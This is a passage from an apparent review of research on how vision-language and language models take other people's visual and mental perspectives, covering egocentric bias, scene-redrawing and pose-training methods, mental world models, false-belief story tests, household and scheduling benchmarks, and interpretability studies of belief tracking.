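Another method is to build the likely mistakes into the answer options. In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) show a card with characters such as "81" printed on it and a toy monkey on the far side. The model has to choose what the monkey sees:

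| Option | What choosing it suggests |
|---|---|
| 18 | the model turned the characters to the monkey's viewpoint |
| 81 | it repeated the camera's view |
| 78 | it confused similar shapes |
| 87 | it guessed |

The 103 models tested averaged 9% correct, below the 25% expected from guessing. They gave the camera's view instead of the other person's in 76% of all answers and chose the similar-looking option in only 8%, so poor visual perception is not the main problem.

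Wang and colleagues also tested 24 of the models on the parts of the task separately. The models recognised that the monkey's view differs from the camera's 90% of the time. When asked to rotate the characters, with no monkey involved, they were right 26% of the time, hardly better than guessing, so most of them lacked a skill that the full task requires. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, one of the better models, had some of this skill but did not reliably use it in the full task. It always recognised that the views differ and rotated the characters correctly 50% of the time, but it answered only 34% of the monkey questions correctly.

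The paper describes the card as upright and the monkey as facing the card's back, where it would see no writing. "18" is the right answer only if the card lies flat between the monkey and the camera. If the pictures match the description, some of the errors come from a flawed question.

Prunty and colleagues gave their models a second task, in which a director on the far side of a four-by-four grid asks for an object. Some cells have closed backs, so the director can't see into them. The models scored higher when they received the grid as text instead of an image, so reading the image caused some of the errors, but the pattern stayed the same. The models had trouble with directions specifically when the director said "leftmost" or "rightmost" from the director's own point of view.

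### Redrawing the scene from the person's position

If models do well from the camera's viewpoint, one remedy is to turn every question into a question of that kind. Lee, Je and colleagues (2025) do this in *Perspective-Aware Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Mental Imagery Simulation*. Their system, APC, works as follows:

1. The vision-language model lists the objects that matter for the question and names the one whose viewpoint is needed.
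2. Other programs find each object in the picture, estimate its distance and work out which way it faces. This gives a rough three-dimensional scene.
3. The system shifts the scene so that the person is at the centre, facing straight ahead.
4. It draws each object as a coloured cube, as seen from the person's position, and rewrites the question. "Is the dog on the man's left?" becomes a question about where a red box appears.
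5. The model answers the new question from the new picture.

The third step is a change of coordinates:

c′ = R(c − p)

Here c is the object's position, p is the person's position, and R is the rotation that turns the person's facing direction to straight ahead. For someone facing the camera, R is a half turn, so a dog one metre to the right of them in the picture is one metre to their left after the rotation.

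Leonardo made the same conversion using positions from motion-capture cameras, whereas APC has to estimate the positions from one picture. APC's cubes are deliberately crude. When Lee and colleagues instead used a program that generates a realistic image from the new viewpoint, the images had so many errors that the model did worse than guessing on left-right questions. Giving the model the coordinates as text worked about as well as the cubes on left-right questions, but on visibility questions in simple scenes the model scored 71% with text and 90% with the cubes.

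### Training on known poses

The second remedy changes the model itself. Photographs rarely come with a record of which way everyone is facing, but computer-generated scenes do. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 on pictures of people and objects with known poses, including computer-generated people. The model learned to predict four points in the image: the position of the person or object and the tips of three arrows pointing to its front, its left and upwards. A small program draws these arrows on the picture, and the model uses the marked picture to answer.

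About a fifth of the examples needed no change of viewpoint. These were meant to teach the model when to leave the arrows out. A second round of training used about 8,000 questions and rewarded only correct final answers.

Turning the arrows by 90 degrees lowered the overall score from 58% to 54%, so the model uses them. But a version that trained and answered without arrows reached 57%. Most of the benefit came from learning about poses and practising on questions. The arrows helped mainly with imagined viewpoints, where no one in the picture stands at the viewpoint.

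Bigverdi et al. (2026), in *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, train a model to generate an image of the view from a marked spot before it answers. Simulated homes make this training possible because the simulator can render the true view from any position.

In *OrientSAM*, Fan and colleagues generated training questions from ordinary images and measured how much each part of their method contributed. On questions about directions from a person's position, their base model scored 35%. Training on the generated questions alone raised this to 42%. Adding an estimate of which way each object faces raised it to 74%, and teaching the model to recognise facing directions before the harder questions raised it to 85%. Most of the improvement came from information about facing direction, but a separate program supplies that estimate, so the result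 doesn't mean that the model learned to see facing direction unaided.

### Reasoning before answering

The third remedy is to let the model write out its reasoning before answering, or reason for longer. The table compares the gains from all three remedies.

| Remedy | Model | Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawing the scene | Qwen2.5-VL | left or right, simple scenes | 43% | 90% |
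| Redrawing the scene | Qwen2.5-VL | left or right, photographs | 35% | 73% |
| Redrawing the scene | Qwen2.5-VL | visible or not, photographs | 45% | 67% |
| Redrawing the scene | Qwen3.5-9B | viewpoint of a person or object | 47% | 28% |
| Training on known poses | Qwen3.5-9B | viewpoint of a person or object | 47% | 54% |
| Training on known poses | Qwen3.5-9B | imagined viewpoint | 45% | 56% |
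| High instead of medium effort | Claude Sonnet 5 | viewpoint of a person or object | 43% | 48% |
| High instead of medium effort | Claude Sonnet 5 | imagined viewpoint | 49% | 46% |

Longer reasoning had mixed effects. It helped Claude Sonnet 5 most on directions from a person's position, raising its score from 51% to 60%. In the monkey task, writing out the reasoning often made the models repeat the camera's view even more.

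Redrawing the scene produced the largest gains with an older model, but it lowered a newer one's scores. A mistake by any program in the chain can make the final answer wrong. The method also changes the viewpoint when it doesn't need to. On questions from the camera's own viewpoint, it cut Qwen3.5-9B's score from 80% to 42%. Results on the same test also vary widely depending on who runs it. For directions from a person's position, Fan and colleagues measured 73% with APC, while Xiao and colleagues measured 38% with APC on Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 66% without it.

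Training on known poses brought smaller gains but kept more of the model's other abilities. Its score from the camera's viewpoint fell from 80% to 74%.

### Adding beliefs to a model of what happens next

Unlike a single picture, a video can show what a person missed a minute ago. In AI, a "world model" is a system that predicts how a scene will change, for example by generating the next frames of a video. Most world models treat people as moving objects.

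Fei and Zhao (2026) propose an extension in *Mental World Modeling*, which appeared at the end of July. Their opening example is a variant of the Sally-Anne story, in which someone puts a woman's mug in the cabinet while she looks away. A system that tracks only objects will wrongly predict that she goes to the cabinet. Researchers were already discussing a separate model for mental states, and the review *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) describes it as a social extension of the physical model.

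In Fei and Zhao's framework, the state of the world has a physical and a mental part:

sₜ = (physical stateₜ, mental stateₜ)

The mental part contains each person's beliefs, goals and emotions, along with social rules and relationships. One round of prediction then runs

sₜ → oₜ → aₜ → sₜ₊₁

where oₜ is what the target perceives and infers, and aₜ is the target's action. The action depends on oₜ and not directly on sₜ, which is how the framework allows for people who act on false beliefs. The joint state resembles that of an interactive POMDP.

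Fei and Zhao's program, MENTIS, gets existing language models to follow this scheme without further training. Suppose Alice wants to keep Bob from finding a folder, and the program has to choose her most likely next action from six options:

1. It lists the physical facts of the scene and the mental states of the people in it.
2. It removes what Alice can't know, which leaves her own view of the situation.
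3. It splits each option into a physical act, such as putting a newspaper over the folder, and its meaning, such as hiding the folder from Bob.
4. For each option, it predicts how the objects and everyone's mental states would change.
5. It scores each outcome by whether Alice would choose it, whether it is physically possible and whether it is socially appropriate.
6. A fixed rule picks the option with the highest total.

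The second step is forward inference, carried out in words instead of geometry.

The test has 448 scenes, of which 320 are written stories, 100 use images and 28 are videos with sound. These are the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for the best of the eight models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Sees only the six options, not the story | 33.2 |
| Answers directly | 69.6 |
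| Reasons before answering | 79.2 |
| Reasons six times and takes a vote | 83.6 |
| Lists physical and mental states, then answers | 87.5 |
| Full MENTIS | 90.7 |
| MENTIS without mental states | 80.1 |
| MENTIS without physical states | 78.0 |
| People | 98.5 |

Nearly half of MENTIS's improvement over direct answers comes from reasoning before answering. Fei and Zhao argue that extra computation can't explain the rest, since voting over six attempts still does worse. But MENTIS predicts a physical and a mental outcome for each of six options, on top of its other steps, so the two methods don't use equal computation. The version without mental states is better evidence. It scores more than ten points lower, and all eight models show a drop. But this version removes goals, emotions and social rules along with beliefs, so it doesn't show how much false beliefs matter.

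Fei and Zhao looked for the weakest step by replacing the program's output with the correct answer, one step at a time. Correcting the predicted outcome of each action added 3.5 points, correcting the description of the scene added 2.8, and correcting the account of the target's view added 1.7. Correcting all four intermediate steps raised the score to 97.0. Working out what the target perceives was a minor source of error here. This may be due more to the test than to the models, because most of the scenes are written stories, in which words can convey who saw what, so a model that fails to turn a "p" into a "d" could still do well on them.

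The videos are closer to what a robot would face, and on them MENTIS raised the score from 64.8 to 90.9. However, it receives selected frames and a transcript of the sound, not continuous video. Removing the sound lowered the score by 6.1 points, and shuffling the frames as well lowered it by another 4.1. The effect of shuffling is of particular interest because an observer needs the order of events to work out who missed what. But with 28 clips, each clip is worth about 3.6 points, so the drop from shuffling is roughly one clip.

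In this test, MENTIS also predicts only one action ahead. *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026), a separate proposal that also uses the name "mental world model", carries its estimate of a person's mental state from each event in a series to the next, and uses it to predict what the person does in the last one.

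## Language models: from false-belief stories to action

Language models receive text, which can state who was in the room and who had left. This removes much of the difficulty of judging what someone sees, so researchers have tested these models with the kind of stories psychologists tell children. Since early 2023, researchers have disagreed about what the models' answers mean. More recent tests also measure whether a model can act on a belief it has identified correctly.

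### The dispute over Kosinski's stories

Michal Kosinski of Stanford University gave language models 40 false-belief tasks. In March 2023, his paper *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* reported that the first version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of them, on par with children of three and a half, and that the second solved 70%, on par with six-year-olds. The published version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), used a much stricter test. Each task has a false-belief story, three closely matched true-belief stories, and a reversed copy of all four, and a model must get all eight right to solve it. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75%, again about the level of six-year-olds. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories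 by hand, so that the models could not have memorised them.

According to Kosinski, these results meant that either the tests are valid and the models have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists have to rethink their tests. Ullman, who had found that GPT-3.5 failed versions of the stories with see-through containers and a phone call, rejected both options. He argued that a revealing failure should outweigh many successes. A machine that gets 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right but fails completely on 213 × 261 has not learned to multiply, however good its average is. He also argued that a test can be valid for people without being valid for a machine that may reach its answers in another way.

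Several of his changes concerned a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, and GPT-3.5 had to complete one sentence about what she believes is in it and another saying that she is delighted to have found it and loves eating a certain food. The table shows the probability the model gave to "chocolate". The first row is Kosinski's original story, in which Sam can't see inside the bag.

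| Version | "She believes that the bag is full of…" | "She loves eating…" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 82% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend she believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |

"Chocolate" is a sensible answer only in the first row. With the transparent bag, the model got Sam's belief wrong but completed the second sentence correctly, with "popcorn" at 58%. Both sentences depend on what Sam thinks is in the bag, so an observer using a single estimate of her belief would have completed them consistently.

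Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) added the missing comparison with people in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. On standard false-belief stories, including newly written ones, people, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all scored close to 100%. The GPT models again did poorly on changes like Ullman's, but a group of 757 people also failed half of those changes. Failing a changed story is therefore weaker evidence against a model than Ullman assumed.

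In another of their tests, GPT-4's answers depended on how the question was worded. Lisa tells Jill that the curtains are horrible, unaware that Jill has just bought them. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually answered that the story didn't make this clear. When asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, it was right every time. Llama 2 had done better than people on the original question, but further tests suggested that it tended to say characters didn't know, whatever the story said.

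### Newer models on harder stories

By 2025 the best models no longer made the early mistakes on short stories. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested whether a model's own knowledge of an object's location distorts its estimate of where a character will look, as it can in adults. At every level of reasoning effort, GPT-5 gave a probability of almost 100% to the container where the character had left the object and 0% to the one where it really was. GPT-4o gave the correct container only 43% in one condition and about 77% in others.

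Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tested language models on very short stories designed to defeat simple shortcuts. In one, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model must say what colour Carol thinks the cup is. The order of the painters varies, so a model can't succeed by repeating the last colour. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed or relied on the order, while three with about 7 billion, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, solved the task. When the researchers changed the text so that Carol saw the other painter, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer to match in 99% of cases. Steele and colleagues also cite *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which found across 41 models that sensitivity to what characters know increases with model size.

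Tests of beliefs about beliefs need stricter controls. In another of their stories, Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model is asked what colour Anna thinks Ben believes it is. A 3-billion-parameter model was right only 28% of the time, worse than choosing between the two colours at random, because it tended to give the true colour. When the story mentioned only one colour, the same model scored 94% because it could copy the answer. A high score therefore means little unless the story contains a plausible wrong answer.

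### A household test with five levels

A correct answer about a belief doesn't show that a model can use it. Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, published a test in October that separates the steps between reading a story and completing a task. In its household part, two simulated people, Alice and Bob, move objects around a house. The model reads a log of everything that happens, and fixed rules determine what each person knows:

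- A person sees everything in the room they are in, except the contents of closed containers.
- A person who moves an object knows where they have put it.
- A message informs only the person who receives it, and it can be wrong.
- If a message conflicts with what the person sees at the same time, the person believes what they see.
- If a person searches the place where they thought an object was and doesn't find it, they no longer know where it is, unless they have learned of another place.
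- Otherwise, beliefs stay as they are.

The fifth rule covers the empty box that Pepper could not handle. The researchers' teaching example shows how the rules work:

| What happens | Where the book is | What Alice perceives | What Alice believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob are in the library | shelf | the book on the shelf | shelf |
| Alice goes to the study, and Bob picks up the book | Bob's hands | nothing about the book | shelf |
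| Bob carries the book into the study | Bob's hands | Bob holding the book | Bob has it |
| Alice returns to the library, and Bob puts the book on a bench in the study | bench | nothing about the book | Bob has it |

At the first level of the test, the model has to say where the book is, which is on the bench. At the second, it has to say what evidence each person has had. Alice, for example, has seen the book on the shelf and in Bob's hands. At the third, it has to say what she believes now, and at the fourth, it has to choose an action that fits her belief, such as where she would go to get the book. At the fifth, the model directs both people through a whole task by giving instructions, sending messages and having them explore. Yin and colleagues put the questions about the world and the evidence in one request, but used separate requests for beliefs and decisions so that a mistaken answer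 about beliefs would not carry over to the decision.

They tested six models at 218 points in 43 household tasks. The three Qwen3.5 models ran with reasoning off, and the other three used medium effort. The table shows the percentage correct and, for whole tasks, the percentage of 40 completed.

| Model | World | Evidence | Belief | Decision | Decision, given the correct beliefs | Whole task | Whole task, given the correct beliefs |
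|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.1 | 33.8 | 49.3 | 66.5 | 100.0 | 12.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.6 | 24.2 | 60.3 | 72.5 | 99.1 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.3 | 42.3 | 62.8 | 82.1 | 100.0 | 55.0 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0 | 75.8 | 71.2 | 87.6 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 86.2 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.0 | 86.5 | 94.7 | 83.9 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 |

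All six models tracked the physical events well, but they differed much more in how well they tracked what each person had learned. Gemini made almost no mistakes about beliefs, and it always chose the right action when given the correct beliefs. When it had to infer the belief and choose an action in a single step, it was wrong about one time in seven. At 26 of the 218 points, it described everyone's beliefs correctly in one request but chose the wrong place in another.

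Conversely, all 145 of Qwen3.5-4B's correct decisions came at points where it had got some of the person's beliefs wrong. A decision may depend on a single belief, so a correct one doesn't show that the model has the rest of the person's perspective right.

Completing a whole task involves difficulties that have little to do with beliefs. Given the correct beliefs, Qwen3.5-9B made 99% of single decisions correctly but completed only one of 40 tasks. In 35 of them, it sent people exploring and never told anyone to fetch anything. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 95% of the tasks although it got more than a quarter of the beliefs wrong. An agent can often recover from a wrong estimate by sending a message or having someone look.

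A simple script that started from what each person believed completed 42 of 43 tasks. Another that started from exploration completed 39, and a third that started from the objects' true locations completed only 13. Part of this gap comes from the rules, which let a person fetch an object only from where that person believes it is. In a real home, people told "it's on the bench" would often both believe it and take it as an instruction to look there.

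### Correct beliefs and wrong plans

In the second part of the test, five people tell the group when they are free, and they need to fit five meetings into 16 time slots. Some existing appointments can move at a stated penalty, and others can't move. Two people then learn that one of their movable appointments has become fixed. They tell either the whole group or a single go-between, so some people may miss the news. The model has to state what each person believes about all five calendars and, in a separate request, work out the lowest-penalty schedule that each person would propose.

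Yin and colleagues compared the two abilities on 91 stories with five people each, or 455 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 got everyone's beliefs completely right, but only 309 of its schedules were the best possible for the person concerned. Qwen3.5-27B found the best schedule for 400 people and got 440 people's beliefs completely right. Qwen3.5-9B found the best schedule for 227 people but got only 66 people's beliefs completely right.

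One of Qwen3.5-27B's answers contains both a solved item and a typical failure. B tells everyone that the appointment in slot 8 can be moved at a cost of 1, but later learns that it can't be moved and tells only D. The first meeting needs B, D and E.

| Person | Knows that B's appointment is fixed | What the model says this person believes | The schedule it gives this person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C and E | no | fixed (wrong) | uses slot 8, at a total cost of 14 (correct) |
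| B | yes | fixed (correct) | uses slot 8 (impossible, as B knows) |
| D | yes | fixed (correct) | avoids slot 8, but costs 22 when 15 was possible |

The schedule for A is correct even though it would fail in reality, because A has no way of knowing it would fail. The same schedule for B ignores something B knows. In the belief request, the model made the opposite error and assumed that A, C and E had information they lacked. If it had based its schedules on the beliefs it stated, it would have planned differently for both A and B.

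The overall planning scores are a weaker measure of perspective-taking than this example. The best schedule for the real calendars was also the best from a person's own point of view in 466 of 485 cases, so a planner that ignored everyone's beliefs could have scored 96%. In the other 19 cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the right schedule every time, Qwen3.5-27B 13 times, Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol 10 times each, and the two smaller Qwen models never. Many of Claude's failures were ordinary mistakes in finding the best schedule. On a matched set of stories, it found 69% of the best schedules unaided and only 84% when given the correct beliefs as tables.

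Scores for beliefs can mislead in the same way. When the news went only to the go-between, a program that assumed everyone knew the true calendars would get 98.5% of the individual entries right, but it would describe only one person in five completely correctly and miss every outdated belief. Yin and colleagues therefore counted a person's calendar beliefs as correct only if all 80 entries were right.

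### Listing first what a person witnessed

One way to improve a model's answers about beliefs is to have it first list what a person saw and heard, then infer the belief from that list. This follows the two steps of forward inference, estimating the observation ôₜ and then applying the update U. It should help because a model that answers from the whole story has also read the object's true location, which the person may not know. If the second step uses only the list, facts the person never learned can't enter the answer. For the transparent container, *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* similarly spelled out steps that state what the character perceives.

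The household test gives current figures for how much such a list can help. In one condition, each model received a correct list of where each person had seen an object or heard it was. The table shows the percentage of beliefs each model got right without and with the list.

| Model | True beliefs | Ignorance | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 54 → 69 | 52 → 57 | 9 → 23 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59 → 92 | 73 → 50 | 7 → 24 |
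| Qwen3.5-27B | 80 → 98 | 46 → 86 | 40 → 81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 → 99.9 | 48 → 85 | 64 → 83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.9 → 99.9 | 100 → 100 | 94 → 100 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92 → 99.7 | 99 → 100 | 88 → 97 |

Qwen3.5-27B and Claude gained the most, mainly on ignorance and false beliefs, where the reader's own knowledge interferes. Claude did worse on ignorance than on false beliefs, so recognising that someone has no belief isn't always the easier task. Even with the list, the two smallest models got fewer than a quarter of the false beliefs right. Having the relevant evidence is not enough if a model can't reliably combine it into a complete account of what someone believes. The list didn't give the order of events or mention unsuccessful searches, so the models still had to find these in the story.

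A model that has to write its own list would probably gain less, because any error in the list would carry over into the second step. In the "evidence" column of the earlier table, Claude produced correct lists 76% of the time and Qwen3.5-27B only 42%. The prompt is therefore most promising for a model that is good at identifying who witnessed what but adds other facts when it states a belief. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini have little left to gain on stories of this kind.

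### Making someone believe something

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (June 2026) have a model choose events that will lead a character to a given belief. This reverses the usual task, in which the model works out what a character believes after a series of events. The model can move people and objects between rooms, put objects into containers or take them out, and change an object's state, such as a laptop's charge, but it can't tell the characters anything. The characters go where the model sends them and believe what they last saw.

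In an example from the instructions for the human participants, Olivia has to end up in the cafeteria and the laptop in the reception, while she still thinks it is in the break room. The solution takes three steps:

1. Bring Olivia and the laptop together in the break room.
2. Send her to the cafeteria.
3. Take the laptop to the reception while she is away.

Olivia has to leave the break room before the laptop does. Otherwise she would see it go, and the goal would fail even though both ended up in the right rooms. So the model has to plan what Olivia will miss as well as what she will see.

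The researchers combined such goals into 600 tasks, some with second-order beliefs, and set them in five places, including a hospital and a hotel. For every task they also wrote a story in which the goals come true, with a question about each goal. A model passed the question version only if it answered every question correctly. The table gives pass rates, and those for true beliefs are calculated from the variances and differences the paper reports.

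| Model | True beliefs: acting | False beliefs: acting | False beliefs: answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% | 84% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% | 77% |
| People | 89% | 55% | not tested |

In 238 of the 440 false-belief tasks, more than half, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all the questions correctly but failed when it had to act. This gap isn't inevitable, since GPT-5 did about equally well at answering and acting. But the tasks GPT-5 failed when answering were mostly different from those it failed when acting. It passed 62 tasks only by answering and 74 only by acting, so acting doesn't simply build on skill at answering questions.

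Claude 3 Haiku matched people on true-belief tasks but failed almost every false-belief task. To give a person a true belief, a model usually has to do little more than bring the person and an object together, so success on these tasks is weak evidence that it tracks beliefs. To create a false belief, the model also has to make sure the person doesn't see the change. Newer models and people did about equally well on first- and second-order goals.

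The comparison with people has limits. The participants used a picture they could click and drag, because people in a pilot study did unexpectedly badly with text alone. Participants also had to pass two practice tasks, which excluded anyone who couldn't reason about a basic false belief.

### Inside the models

Test scores don't show how a model reaches its answers. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, looked for the method inside Llama-3-70B. A language model passes a text through many layers. At each layer, every word has a list of numbers, its activations, and later words can draw on those of earlier ones. In one of the stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. According to the researchers' account, the model handles a question about Carla's belief in four steps:

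1. It labels Bob, the bottle and the beer as the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee as the second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels of Carla and the cup next to the coffee's own. It does the same for Bob and the bottle at "beer".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it searches for the drink stored with those labels and retrieves "second drink".
4. It uses "second drink" to look up the word itself, "coffee".

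Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. To test the account, they ran the model on a second story, in which Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are different, so the right answer is "tea". They then copied activations from the second run into the first, just before the model gave its answer.

| What they copied | The model's answer to the first story |
|---|---|
| nothing | coffee |
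| activations from a layer between 34 and 52 | beer |
| activations from a layer after 56 | tea |

"Beer" is the informative result because it is wrong for both stories. If the middle layers had already contained the answer as a word, the copy would have produced "tea". Instead, they contained something like "first drink", which is beer in the original story. Matching the question to a memorised story would not explain this mistake.

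When a story states that one character can watch another, the model uses another lookback. It marks the sentence about who can see whom and uses that mark to retrieve information when it reaches the question. Copying the activations from a story where Bob can see Carla into one where he can't changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the retrieved information identifies the person being watched, but they could not confirm this using stories with only two characters.

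The researchers found the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. They ran each experiment on 80 cases that the model already answered correctly. The evidence is weaker beyond these simple stories. In BigToM, a set of more natural stories, Llama-3-70B seemed to use similar steps but encoded the information in different parts of its activations. With three characters, none of the three models consistently answered the questions that depended on who could see whom. In the main stories, each container is filled only once, so a character either knows what is in it or doesn't. Only the preliminary BigToM results involve false beliefs.

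Steele and colleagues studied false beliefs in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In their basic example, Anna believes a cup is blue, but it is really red. They found that a small part of the activations carries the colour, and that it works the same way for Anna's belief and the real cup. A replacement for this part, trained to change the answer about Anna's belief, changed the answer about the real cup almost as effectively. A different part, active when the model processes the question, selects which colour to report. When they copied this second part from a story about another object in another colour, the answer changed in 100% of cases from the cup's real colour to the one Anna believed, not to the other story's colour. Removing it from OLMo-2-7B reduced correct answers about beliefs from 96% to 0%.

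Leonardo has a separate store for each person, whereas these models seem to record values in a common form and select whose version to report when asked. This could explain why one model gives inconsistent answers to two requests about the same person, because each request starts a new search through the text. Nobody has tested this explanation on the household or calendar stories, which are far longer than the sentences Steele and colleagues used.

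### Tracking beliefs or following a familiar story

A model could pass the original false-belief stories either by tracking beliefs or by continuing a familiar kind of story. GPT-3.5's answers fit the second explanation better, because it predicted that even the character who had moved the cat would look for it in its old place.

The household results suggest that the best models of 2026 track beliefs. A model that always reported the true location would get every question about true beliefs right and every question about false beliefs wrong. A model that assumed people who had been away were mistaken would do badly on true beliefs and on ignorance. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 94% on true beliefs, false beliefs and ignorance, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored at least 88%. The stories also include messages, so a rule about where people last saw something isn't enough. A rule about what they last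 saw or heard would still work, and these tests can't distinguish a model that follows this rule consistently from one with a broader concept of belief.

GPT-5's success at producing false beliefs supports the same conclusion, since it had to put events in an order that no story supplied. But the setting affected the models in that study more than it affected people. Compared with the government building, the models did better in the hotel and worse at the wedding reception, although the goals had the same structure. This suggests their skill still depends partly on familiar wording.

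Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend ruling out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, one at a time, as researchers do with animals. Experiments inside a language model's network also offer evidence that animal studies rarely can. Steele and colleagues altered a small part of a model's activations without changing the story, and the model's answer changed from what one person believed to what was true. A similar experiment during a household task could show whether the same part also controls the model's actions.
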